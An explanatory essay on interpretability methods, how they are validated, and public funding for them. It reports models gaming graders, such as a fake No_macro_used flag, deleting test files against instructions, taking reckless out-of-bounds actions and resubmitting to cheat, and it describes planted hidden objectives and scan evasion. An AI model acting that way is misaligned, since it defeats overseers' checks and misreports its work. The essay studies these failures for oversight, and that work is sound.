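# Public funding and incentives for interpretability research, and the timing of regulation

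## What interpretability research can and cannot yet show

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, chiefly by examining the computations inside it. A government that wants more of it can fund the research, require companies to use the methods, or fund the research now and require the methods later, once they are good enough to serve as a legal test. The choice depends partly on how good the methods already are.

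### Looking inside a model

Most interpretability research concerns large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model stores billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training. As it runs, it computes many more, called activations, which change with every token. The weights and activations together are the model's internals. Anyone who has the weights can read all of these numbers, but none is labelled. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as any work that aims to explain or analyse a model, and argues that the field still has no shared way to tell when such work has succeeded.

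The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher records a model's activations while it reads text with some property, such as prompts that announce a test, and again while it reads matching text without that property. Subtracting the average of the second set of activations from the average of the first gives a direction, v. For any new activation h, a high dot product v·h suggests that the property is present. The researcher has to know in advance which property to look for and have examples of it.

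A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train, without labelled examples, to rebuild each of a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the a's at zero. The dictionary entries are called features. Researchers, or another AI model, name a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active. The name is an interpretation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check the name directly.

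Newer methods translate a model's activations into plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared error between the original and the reconstruction small, and by the end the reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reward doesn't require the texts to be true, or even readable. They are in readable English mainly because the researchers first train both copies on summaries.

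The translations contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the method produced the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Themes were right more often than details, and a statement that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for statements about the input text, because there is no comparable text against which to check statements about the model's own reasoning.

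The researchers therefore also ran causal tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had to finish a couplet that naturally ends in "rabbit", and the text translation of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote this text to mention a mouse instead, converted it back into an activation, and pushed the model's activation in that direction. With a strong enough push, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

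A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method produces after the decision, such as a simple formula that an analyst fits to one loan refusal. It can be plausible and useful to the applicant without matching how the model reached the decision, which matters for legal duties to explain decisions. Translations of a model's activations into prose are fairly close to post-hoc explanations. They start from the real activations, but a language model writes them, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other text it writes.

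### How developers use it

AI companies usually publish a long safety document, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding security holes. Its *System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on the model's internals.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to monitor the model during training. Staff listed worrying concepts, including deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and an automated procedure found the matching features. They then sampled transcripts of training sessions and selected those where a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another AI model sorted these transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those that merely discussed deception, and people read the most worrying of the rest. The process flagged one transcript because a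 "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria, which it eventually found.

Researchers can use a threshold like that to find unusual transcripts but not to count bad ones, because about one ordinary transcript in a hundred will cross it for any given feature.

In one case, a model used macros even though the task instructions forbade them, and it put a variable called No_macro_used, set to True, at the top of its script. The text it wrote never referred to a grader, but its translated activations did, and they described the variable as a trick to get past automatic checks.

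The company also tried to measure how often the model recognised that it was being tested, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when this happens. In its automated behavioural audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of such recognition, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some sign, which in most cases was visible only in the model's internals. In ordinary coding sessions, about 0.3% of turns showed some sign (seven of roughly 2,700).

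It is hard to say how far to trust such figures. A linear probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the translations. In another session, the model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify test files. The translations often referred to grading, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for it. Anthropic was inclined to believe the translations and suspected that its autoencoder was too small. That may well be right, but nobody knows the true value, so choosing between the two methods is a matter of judgement.

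Even an accurately named feature can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Researchers took a session in which a model had searched for login credentials and artificially strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code. The model then searched for credentials less often because it more frequently refused the task.

Anthropic has issued several cards since, the latest for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were out of bounds. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, that release also reported that about 24% of training episodes in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating contained hidden signs that the model was aware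 of being graded.

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model reasons about its own grading in its chain of thought. This written reasoning may not reflect the model's real reasons, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, the case for investing in methods that examine a model's internals becomes stronger, even with their current faults.

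Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is based on a framework with established protocols for four kinds of severe risk, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The framework had only an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Scanning a model's internals would be most useful for this risk.

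### Five conditions for a compulsory test

Anthropic's staff can treat a reading as a lead. They follow it up by other means, and if it was wrong they have lost an afternoon. A mandate would put far more weight on the same reading, since it might decide whether a company may sell a product or has to pay a fine. Before a law required a method as a test, the method should meet five conditions:

1. Researchers have checked it on models whose flaws they already knew.
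2. Other teams who apply it to the same model get the same answer.
3. Its miss rate and its false-alarm rate are known.
4. It still works on a model that someone has trained to evade it.
5. An examiner from outside the company can carry it out.

The five conditions apply to a test that a model can fail. A law could instead require companies to run a scan and publish the result, with no consequence attached, and rough error rates would be enough for that.

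### Checking against known answers

Researchers have made the most progress on testing interpretability methods against known answers. They usually plant a flaw in a model and see whether people who do not know about the flaw can find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of this process. First, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and some were dangerous, such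 as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Then the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams searched the model for worrying behaviour and its cause without knowing about its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read the answers, as a customer would, did not.

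Access to training data makes it hard to credit this result to interpretability. A team that can search the data may find the fictitious study without understanding anything about the model's computations. Later work with AI agents in place of human teams supports this concern. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the planted documents, and failed with one whose training data did not. The autoencoder may therefore have been working as a search engine for incriminating text.

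Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with their translation method. They trained the translator on generic text that contained none of the planted documents. Agents with this tool could identify the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. This is the best result so far for reading internals on this task, but it has limitations. The researchers had widened the grading rules to count evidence from internals, because they thought the old rules gave it too little credit. A translator they trained on a later layer of the model did not pick up the central concept. Agents that could search the early training data, which contained the invented study, did well by search alone, so translation added nothing.

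One planted flaw is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent questioned each model, either through ordinary chat alone or with one extra tool. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and neither read nor altered the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the target model continued. Tools that read or altered internals helped on some of the easier targets, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did little or nothing on others. One of these tools, which pushes the model's activations towards honesty, cut success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have, which misled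 the agent.

One of the individual successes involved a model with a bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs with varied prompts from a second AI model.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws arising diffusely during ordinary training could be harder to find than planted ones, because narrow training of the kind they used alters a small and fairly legible part of a model. A high audit score also partly reflects the choice of test models if those models readily state their biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares audits across a family of models with planted biases and reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an audit without internal tools succeeded.

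### Whether the inside view adds anything

An interpretability method can pass a test with known answers and still be pointless to require if a simpler method works as well. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and found that linear probes, a simpler method, did better. The team then moved effort away from sparse autoencoders.

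Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. They tested sparse autoencoders where they should help a classifier most: when data is scarce, imbalanced, or mislabeled, or when new data differs from the training data. They also used them to find misleading correlations and identify poor datasets. The autoencoders looked promising on these tasks at first, but simple baselines achieved similar results.

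Linear probes also use a model's internals, so these results count against sparse autoencoders but not against the whole approach of studying internals. The results also provide little evidence about what people most want sparse autoencoders to do, which is to find problems that nobody thought to look for, something a probe cannot do.

*Pando* (2026) helps to explain when examining a model's internals is useful. This benchmark uses test models that explain their own decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning the model worked as well as or better than every internal method. When they were false or missing, some internal methods helped, particularly one that traces which parts of the input most affect the output. A regulator would care most about models whose explanations cannot be trusted, so this result supports the case for interpretability,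 though a narrower one than its advocates often make.

### Repeatability and error rates

Other teams have rarely repeated these studies. A blind audit with human teams works only once, since afterwards everyone knows the answer. AI agents can repeat an audit any number of times, but the re-run of the 2025 audit used a different agent and set-up from the earlier automated version, so the two results are not directly comparable. Rewording a question changed scores by as much as 10% in a related tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to answer questions about activations. The teams also overlap, as Samuel Marks is an author of the original audit, *AuditBench* and the translation paper. Both later teams have released models and code, which should make outside replication easier.

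Error rates are in a worse state, and they matter more than one might expect. Take a scan with invented numbers. It catches 90% of flawed behaviours and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and 1% of all behaviours are flawed. Out of 10,000 behaviours, 100 are flawed, and the scan catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 are sound, and it flags 495 of those. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right:

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

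Only about 15% of the scan's alarms are right. The scan is still useful to an engineer, who can find 90 flaws by reading 585 cases instead of 10,000. But a regulator who blocked a product because of a single alarm would be wrong more than five times in six. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, since only 10 of the 9,415 behaviours that raise no alarm are flawed, or roughly one in 940.

Doing this calculation for a real method requires its rates of hits and false alarms, and the published studies mostly don't report both. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent name ten possible behaviours for each model and counted a success if any of the ten was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour. This is a reasonable way to compare tools, but it measures only hits, not false alarms.

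Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer by applying their measure of test awareness to 50 transcripts of real coding work, none of which was a test. It flagged two, or 4%, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14% (the exact 95% interval). Replacing the 5% in the example with these two figures makes the share of alarms that are right about 65% and 6%, respectively. A share of 65% might support a legal presumption, but 6% would hardly justify sending a letter. The researchers advise using the measure only to compare one set of transcripts with another, because a reading of 20% does not mean the model has a 20% belief that it is being tested.

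Running the tool on several thousand transcripts instead of 50 would narrow the interval a great deal. The miss rate is harder to measure, because that requires models with flaws like the ones people fear, and no one yet knows what those flaws look like.

### Models trained to evade the test

Existing methods do badly at finding behaviours that a model has been trained to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in models, then trained the models not to admit to them when questioned. Against the more effective of their two training methods, an agent with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than one using chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

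That training targeted admissions in conversation. Nobody had trained these models against the internal tools themselves, which would be a harder test and is the one a mandate would create. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that failed a certain scan. A developer with a failing model would adjust it and scan again until it passed. The adjustments might remove the flaw or leave it in a form the scan misses, and the passing result would look the same either way. This could happen without any intent to deceive. Anthropic states that it sometimes fixed training problems its monitoring revealed but never used the readings directly as a training signal. A company can keep to that rule when no one else cares about the readings, but doing so would be harder if sales depended on them.

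A regulator could keep some scans secret and change them from year to year. That would help, but it would require several different methods that all work, and these do not exist yet.

### Outside examiners

Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require a model's weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models generally keep private. The methods also require detailed knowledge of model internals and specialised software, which few people outside the field have. Translation also requires the examiner to train two modified copies of the model.

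The need for expertise may ease first. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and investigated without human help. It often used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could feed the target model raw text, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better.

Better science does not solve the problem of access. Outsiders can practise on models with public weights, such as the Llama and Qwen models behind *AuditBench*, but a law would mainly target private models. The team that failed in the 2025 audit had only an ordinary customer's access, and outside examiners today often have much the same. Legislators could change that by statute without waiting for any method to mature, but they cannot legislate measured error rates or methods that withstand evasion, which require funded research.

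## Why companies may fund too little of this research

AI companies already pay for much of the research on model internals, so a government that adds public money needs a reason to expect that they will fund too little of it. The usual reason is that a company pays the whole cost of a project but gets only part of the benefit.

### The public-good argument

A company keeps adding research projects as long as the next one brings in at least as much as it costs. It counts only its own gain, such as a more reliable product or an edge in sales. If it publishes the findings, rivals can use them for free, users get safer models from several companies, and regulators learn what to look for, but the company's accounts don't include these benefits. Economists call published knowledge a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using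 it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a project costs 10, the company that funds it gains 6, and everyone else gains 14. The total gain is 20, twice the cost, but the company would lose 4, so it declines. It would need a subsidy of at least 4, enough to break even, to change its decision. With a subsidy of 4, the public pays 4 and gains 14.

The argument depends on publication, and interpretability researchers do publish a lot. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from rival companies, nonprofits and universities to set out the field's unsolved problems. Disappointing results spread too, and other teams could learn for free from Google DeepMind's setback with sparse autoencoders.

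But a company can also keep its findings secret. Suppose secrecy raises its gain from 6 to 11 and cuts everyone else's from 14 to 3. The company now does the research without help, but the total gain is 14 instead of 20. It nets 1 if it keeps the findings secret and would lose 4 if it published them, so the government would have to pay it 5 to publish. A subsidy that didn't require publication would change nothing, because the company could take the money and still keep its findings secret.

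Some American organizations already argue that companies fund too little of this research. *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams from the US military's research agency, DARPA, says the security problems it lists "lack immediate commercial payoff" and are therefore underfunded. Interpretability is one of the guide's three research areas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar case for treating interpretability as a national research priority. Neither document measures the shortfall, and DARPA's claim covers military and intelligence needs rather than interpretability as a whole.

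### Research that would have happened anyway

Now suppose the company's own gain from the project is 12 instead of 6. It would do the project without a subsidy, so a subsidy of 4 would raise its profits by 4 without adding any research, which means the subsidy's additionality is zero.

A government can't see which case it is in, and the company has every reason to understate its gain. Any programme will therefore fund a mixture. Let p be the share of funded projects that would not have happened without the money. Each project costs the public 4 and brings everyone else an extra 14p on average, so the programme pays off for the public when

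14p > 4, or p > 0.29

The public gains even if two thirds of the projects would have gone ahead anyway. But the threshold depends on the invented numbers. If each project were worth 5 to others instead of 14, at least 80% of the projects would have to be additional.

Public funding probably adds the most to research that companies gain least from. A developer gains a lot from a tool that gives it good leads. It gains much less from measuring the tool's false-alarm rate precisely enough to satisfy a court, or from having a rival's team repeat the result, though a compulsory test would need both.

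### Methods from outside the companies

A separate argument for public funding would hold even if companies spent plenty on this research. A regulator that judges a model by a method the model's developer designed has to trust the developer's choices about what to measure and what counts as a pass. This can go wrong even if the developer acts in good faith, because its researchers will naturally build tools for the failures they expect and test them on the models they have.

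In the example, paying a university for the whole project would cost the public 10, compared with 4 for subsidising the company. For the extra 6, the public would get a method that does not come from a firm the regulator will judge.

Some outside specialists already exist, but their access depends on the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations that will examine its safety work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. The company's chief executive,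 Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot breaks that promise but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Voluntary access is a weak basis for regulation, however, because the company can withdraw it.

Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, is one of OpenAI's four assessors and has ties to both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among its investors. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and had held talks with it. Goodfire's findings may still be sound, and OpenAI's protocols for assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off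 periods. But a regulator would want at least one capable team with no such ties.

### How much money goes in

The firmest figures are for venture capital. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 (Deng 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*) and $50 million the next year. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The three rounds total $207 million, but that is the amount raised rather than spent, and it pays for products and customer work as well as research.

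Headcounts allow a rough estimate of the rest. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed one of the field's founders in 2025, says the whole field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour, or $300,000 for a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, 30 to 60 people would cost $9–18 million a year, and each hundred researchers would cost $30 million.

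Paying a field of several hundred people would then cost roughly $100 million a year. The true figure could easily be half or several times that. Leading companies may pay much more than $150 an hour, many academic researchers are students who earn far less, and the estimate leaves out the cost of computing.

The headcounts also don't show how much of the money comes from companies, foundations or governments. Interpretability research is hard to separate from other work in any case. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now does much work that falls outside the traditional field, and AI Forge divides its effort among interpretability, control and resistance to attack. A government can hardly judge what its money adds without knowing what companies already do. The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that its funding proposals may require a clearer understanding of which companies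 make enough effort.

### Commercial reasons to invest

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He added that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He gave mortgage lending as an example of a market that opaque models cannot enter, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A company with such prospects may well expect to gain more than 10 from the project in the example, in which case it would need no subsidy.

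Investors seem to agree. OpenAI reportedly considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation for the start-up. Goodfire works with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, among others. It reports that using interpretability during training halved a language model's hallucinations, or made-up statements. It also reports finding a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data.

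These customers are paying for better models and for discoveries. Most of them would have little use for a published false-alarm rate for a deception detector. So the commercial boom weakens the case for subsidising interpretability in general much more than it weakens the case for funding validation.

Goodfire's work on hallucinations also shows that research on a model's internals can make it more capable. A model that makes up fewer facts is safer and easier to sell. The Federation of American Scientists counts faster adoption of AI and a stronger American lead among the benefits of the research. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count some of these benefits as harms. The project in the example has a total gain of 20 and a cost of 10, so it remains worthwhile as long as the harm is below 10, but any figure for that harm would be largely guesswork. The projects that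 do most for capabilities are also the ones that companies have most reason to fund themselves, so a public funder has two reasons not to fund them.

### Whether the work deserves priority

Even if companies underfund interpretability, public money might do more good elsewhere in AI safety. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for giving fewer resources to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule of air, and that a model with terabytes of weights may have no faithful explanation that a person could hold in mind. A short explanation has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

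Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to drive a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. In BERT, an early language model, one neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did a single task, but the neurons they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons.

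Representation engineering also reads and alters a model's internals, so a funder who took their advice would still be funding interpretability in the broad sense. The dispute is largely about which kind of interpretability to fund.

Google DeepMind's team has since conceded much of the criticism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team can measure its progress on test tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's study of a model that could tell when it was being tested, in which pushing the activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but work, and that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

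A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to this retreat, arguing that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a decent argument for public funding, because companies seldom pay for work with such distant returns. But it applies to nearly all basic research, so it is not a reason to put interpretability ahead of other safety work.

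The deeper disagreement is about whether large models can be usefully explained at all. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, traces one form of this doubt to the belief that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they describe, until nobody can use them. That may be true of complete explanations, but partial ones have already proved useful. Anthropic's staff caught misbehaviour during training by monitoring features, and agents given translated activations found the cause of a planted flaw. It is therefore no longer fair to call the returns "roughly nonexistent". However, the most effective tool in *AuditBench* did not use the model's internals. A sensible funder would back several kinds of method, compare each with a cheap alternative, and be wary of betting heavily on complete explanations.

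### What automated researchers change

AI agents can now do some safety research for a fraction of what human researchers cost. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring, then started again, able to see the whole team's results.

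For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

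In the invented example, if the cost of the research falls from 10 to 5, a company that gains 6 goes ahead without a subsidy. Automation could therefore remove some of the underfunding by itself, at least for work that agents do well.

The experiment tested ways of training models to behave better, though, not ways of understanding them. It also relied on existing benchmarks, which gave the agents a score to improve. The nearest equivalent for interpretability is a collection of test models like *AuditBench*, but scored for false alarms as well as hits. One collection would not be enough, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Good benchmarks are themselves public goods, since they take skilled work to build and cost almost nothing to copy. As the research itself gets cheaper, public money may do the most good if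 it is spent on benchmarks.

Agents are less trustworthy on tasks without known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, which would leave everyone confident in a false result. Naming a feature inside a model is hard to supervise in this way. Agents can also cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

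Automation also makes it harder for a public laboratory to be independent. The agents in this experiment ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the firms that a regulator would have to judge. A laboratory that used these agents to examine Anthropic's models would save on salaries but depend on Anthropic's own model to do the research. It could reduce this dependence by repeating important results with agents from another company, or with open models that it runs itself.

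## Research grants and shared facilities

Governments mostly support interpretability research through push funding, which pays for research before anyone knows the result. This funding usually comes as a grant or research contract and covers salaries, students, travel and sometimes computing time. Some governments also give help in kind, such as time on a shared computer.

### How a grant works

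An agency chooses a topic and publishes a call describing the research it wants, who may apply and how much it will pay. Research teams send in short outlines. Reviewers pick the most promising and invite those teams to write a full proposal or present one in person. The agency then negotiates a contract with the winners and pays them in instalments as they work. At the end, each team reports what it found, and a team that made an honest attempt keeps the money even if it failed.

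Grants suit research whose results nobody can describe in advance. In 2015, no government could have ordered a tool for translating a language model's activations into English, because nobody knew to ask for one. Grants also suit universities, which can't pay a team for years in the hope of a reward. But the public also pays for the projects that fail. If each grant costs $1 million and one in five leads to a usable method, each usable method costs $5 million on average. The funding agency can calculate this only if it decided beforehand what counts as usable. If it only asked for "more trustworthy AI", almost any published paper will look like a success.

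Grants are also slow, and AI models change a good deal between the call for proposals and the first payment. A university that wins a grant, however large, may still be unable to study the models that matter most, because companies keep the weights of their strongest models private.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran the best-known early programme, Explainable AI (XAI). The agency began planning it in 2015 and published the call in August 2016, and teams worked on it from May 2017 until 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe the goal as AI systems that can explain their reasoning to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. They had in mind both an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from a program that sifts large amounts of data, and an operator who sends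 an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know what it is likely to do.

Eleven teams built explainable systems: five for data analysis, three for autonomous machines and three for both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as the government's evaluator.

The teams followed three strategies. Some modified deep neural networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations. Others built models that a person could follow from the start, such as lists of rules. A third group left a trained model unchanged and fitted a simpler model to how its outputs changed with its inputs, which yields a post-hoc explanation. One company, Charles River Analytics, came closer to today's work on model internals. It looked for how a network represented concepts familiar to its users, then added or removed those concepts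 and recorded how the network's decisions changed.

DARPA required the teams to test their explanations on people. Participants performed a task using the explainable system with full explanations, with partial ones and with none. The evaluators also included a standard system that could not produce explanations. The difference between full explanations and none shows what the explanations contribute, and the comparison with the standard system shows whether making a system explainable reduced its accuracy. Researchers measured how satisfied the users were, how well they could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

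Turek, the programme's second manager, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that about 12,700 people took part in these studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved participants' performance only if the task was hard enough for the help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could make people do worse.

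People liking an explanation is weak evidence that it is true. Their performance on a task is better evidence, because a misleading explanation should eventually cause them to make mistakes. However, 10,800 of the participants worked through a study on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and probably few of them were intelligence analysts.

Some individual projects had clearer results. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare developed a method for explaining an algorithm's classifications of medical images that might show a collapsed lung. It justified each classification with examples chosen to teach radiologists how the algorithm works. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's output more accurately than they predicted the condition. This is useful for oversight because a doctor who can predict the output has a better chance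 of noticing when to ignore it.

A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool to help people find backdoors in models. An attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with a model's training so that it behaves normally until it sees a particular pattern, then gives the wrong answer. The tool produced altered images that hinted at the hidden pattern, and a person could then test the suspected pattern. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. Of everything Turek describes, this comes closest to the kind of test a regulator might use, because the flaws had been planted deliberately and each could be marked as found or missed. *AuditBench* uses the same basic design.

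The programme began on the assumption that more explainable models would be less accurate. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a counterexample, a technique that checks whether an image classifier bases its decision on the same kind of evidence as it did in training and corrects the decision if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and by 1.4 percentage points each on pictures of dogs and of aircraft. Goodfire's later work on hallucinations is another case in which research on explanation made models more capable.

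When XAI ended in 2021, its managers and its evaluator concluded that they had been too ambitious in hoping for a computational model of how explanation works in a person's mind. They had also planned to test the teams on common problems set by the government, but decided early on that exploring many different problems would be more valuable. They found no universal solution, since different audiences need different explanations, as when a doctor explains a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a review board. They thought the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers. Measuring whether an explanation works remained difficult, though they developed a scoring system for the quality of user studies.

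Dropping the common problems was reasonable for a programme that wanted breadth, but it made the eleven teams' methods hard to rank. A regulator choosing between them would need a ranking most. One team's retrospective, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, adds that many agents trained by trial and error seemed to perform well but were too brittle to explain. If a system's behaviour has no stable pattern, an explanation may have little to describe.

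XAI began with image classifiers and game-playing agents, but by its end researchers' attention was shifting to large language models. Several teams had worked on saliency maps, one of the methods that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise. Much of what lasted was probably less tied to particular models: trained researchers, better experiments on users, and a public collection of code and papers.

### The National Science Foundation's safety grants

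In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. NSF invited research on several subjects, including inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that testing it from the outside would miss. It announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million, that autumn.

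NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at ordinary tasks. This is a practical way to avoid subsidising capabilities, but it depends on reviewers correctly guessing a project's effects from its proposal. The Berkeley result suggests that researchers themselves don't always know these effects in advance.

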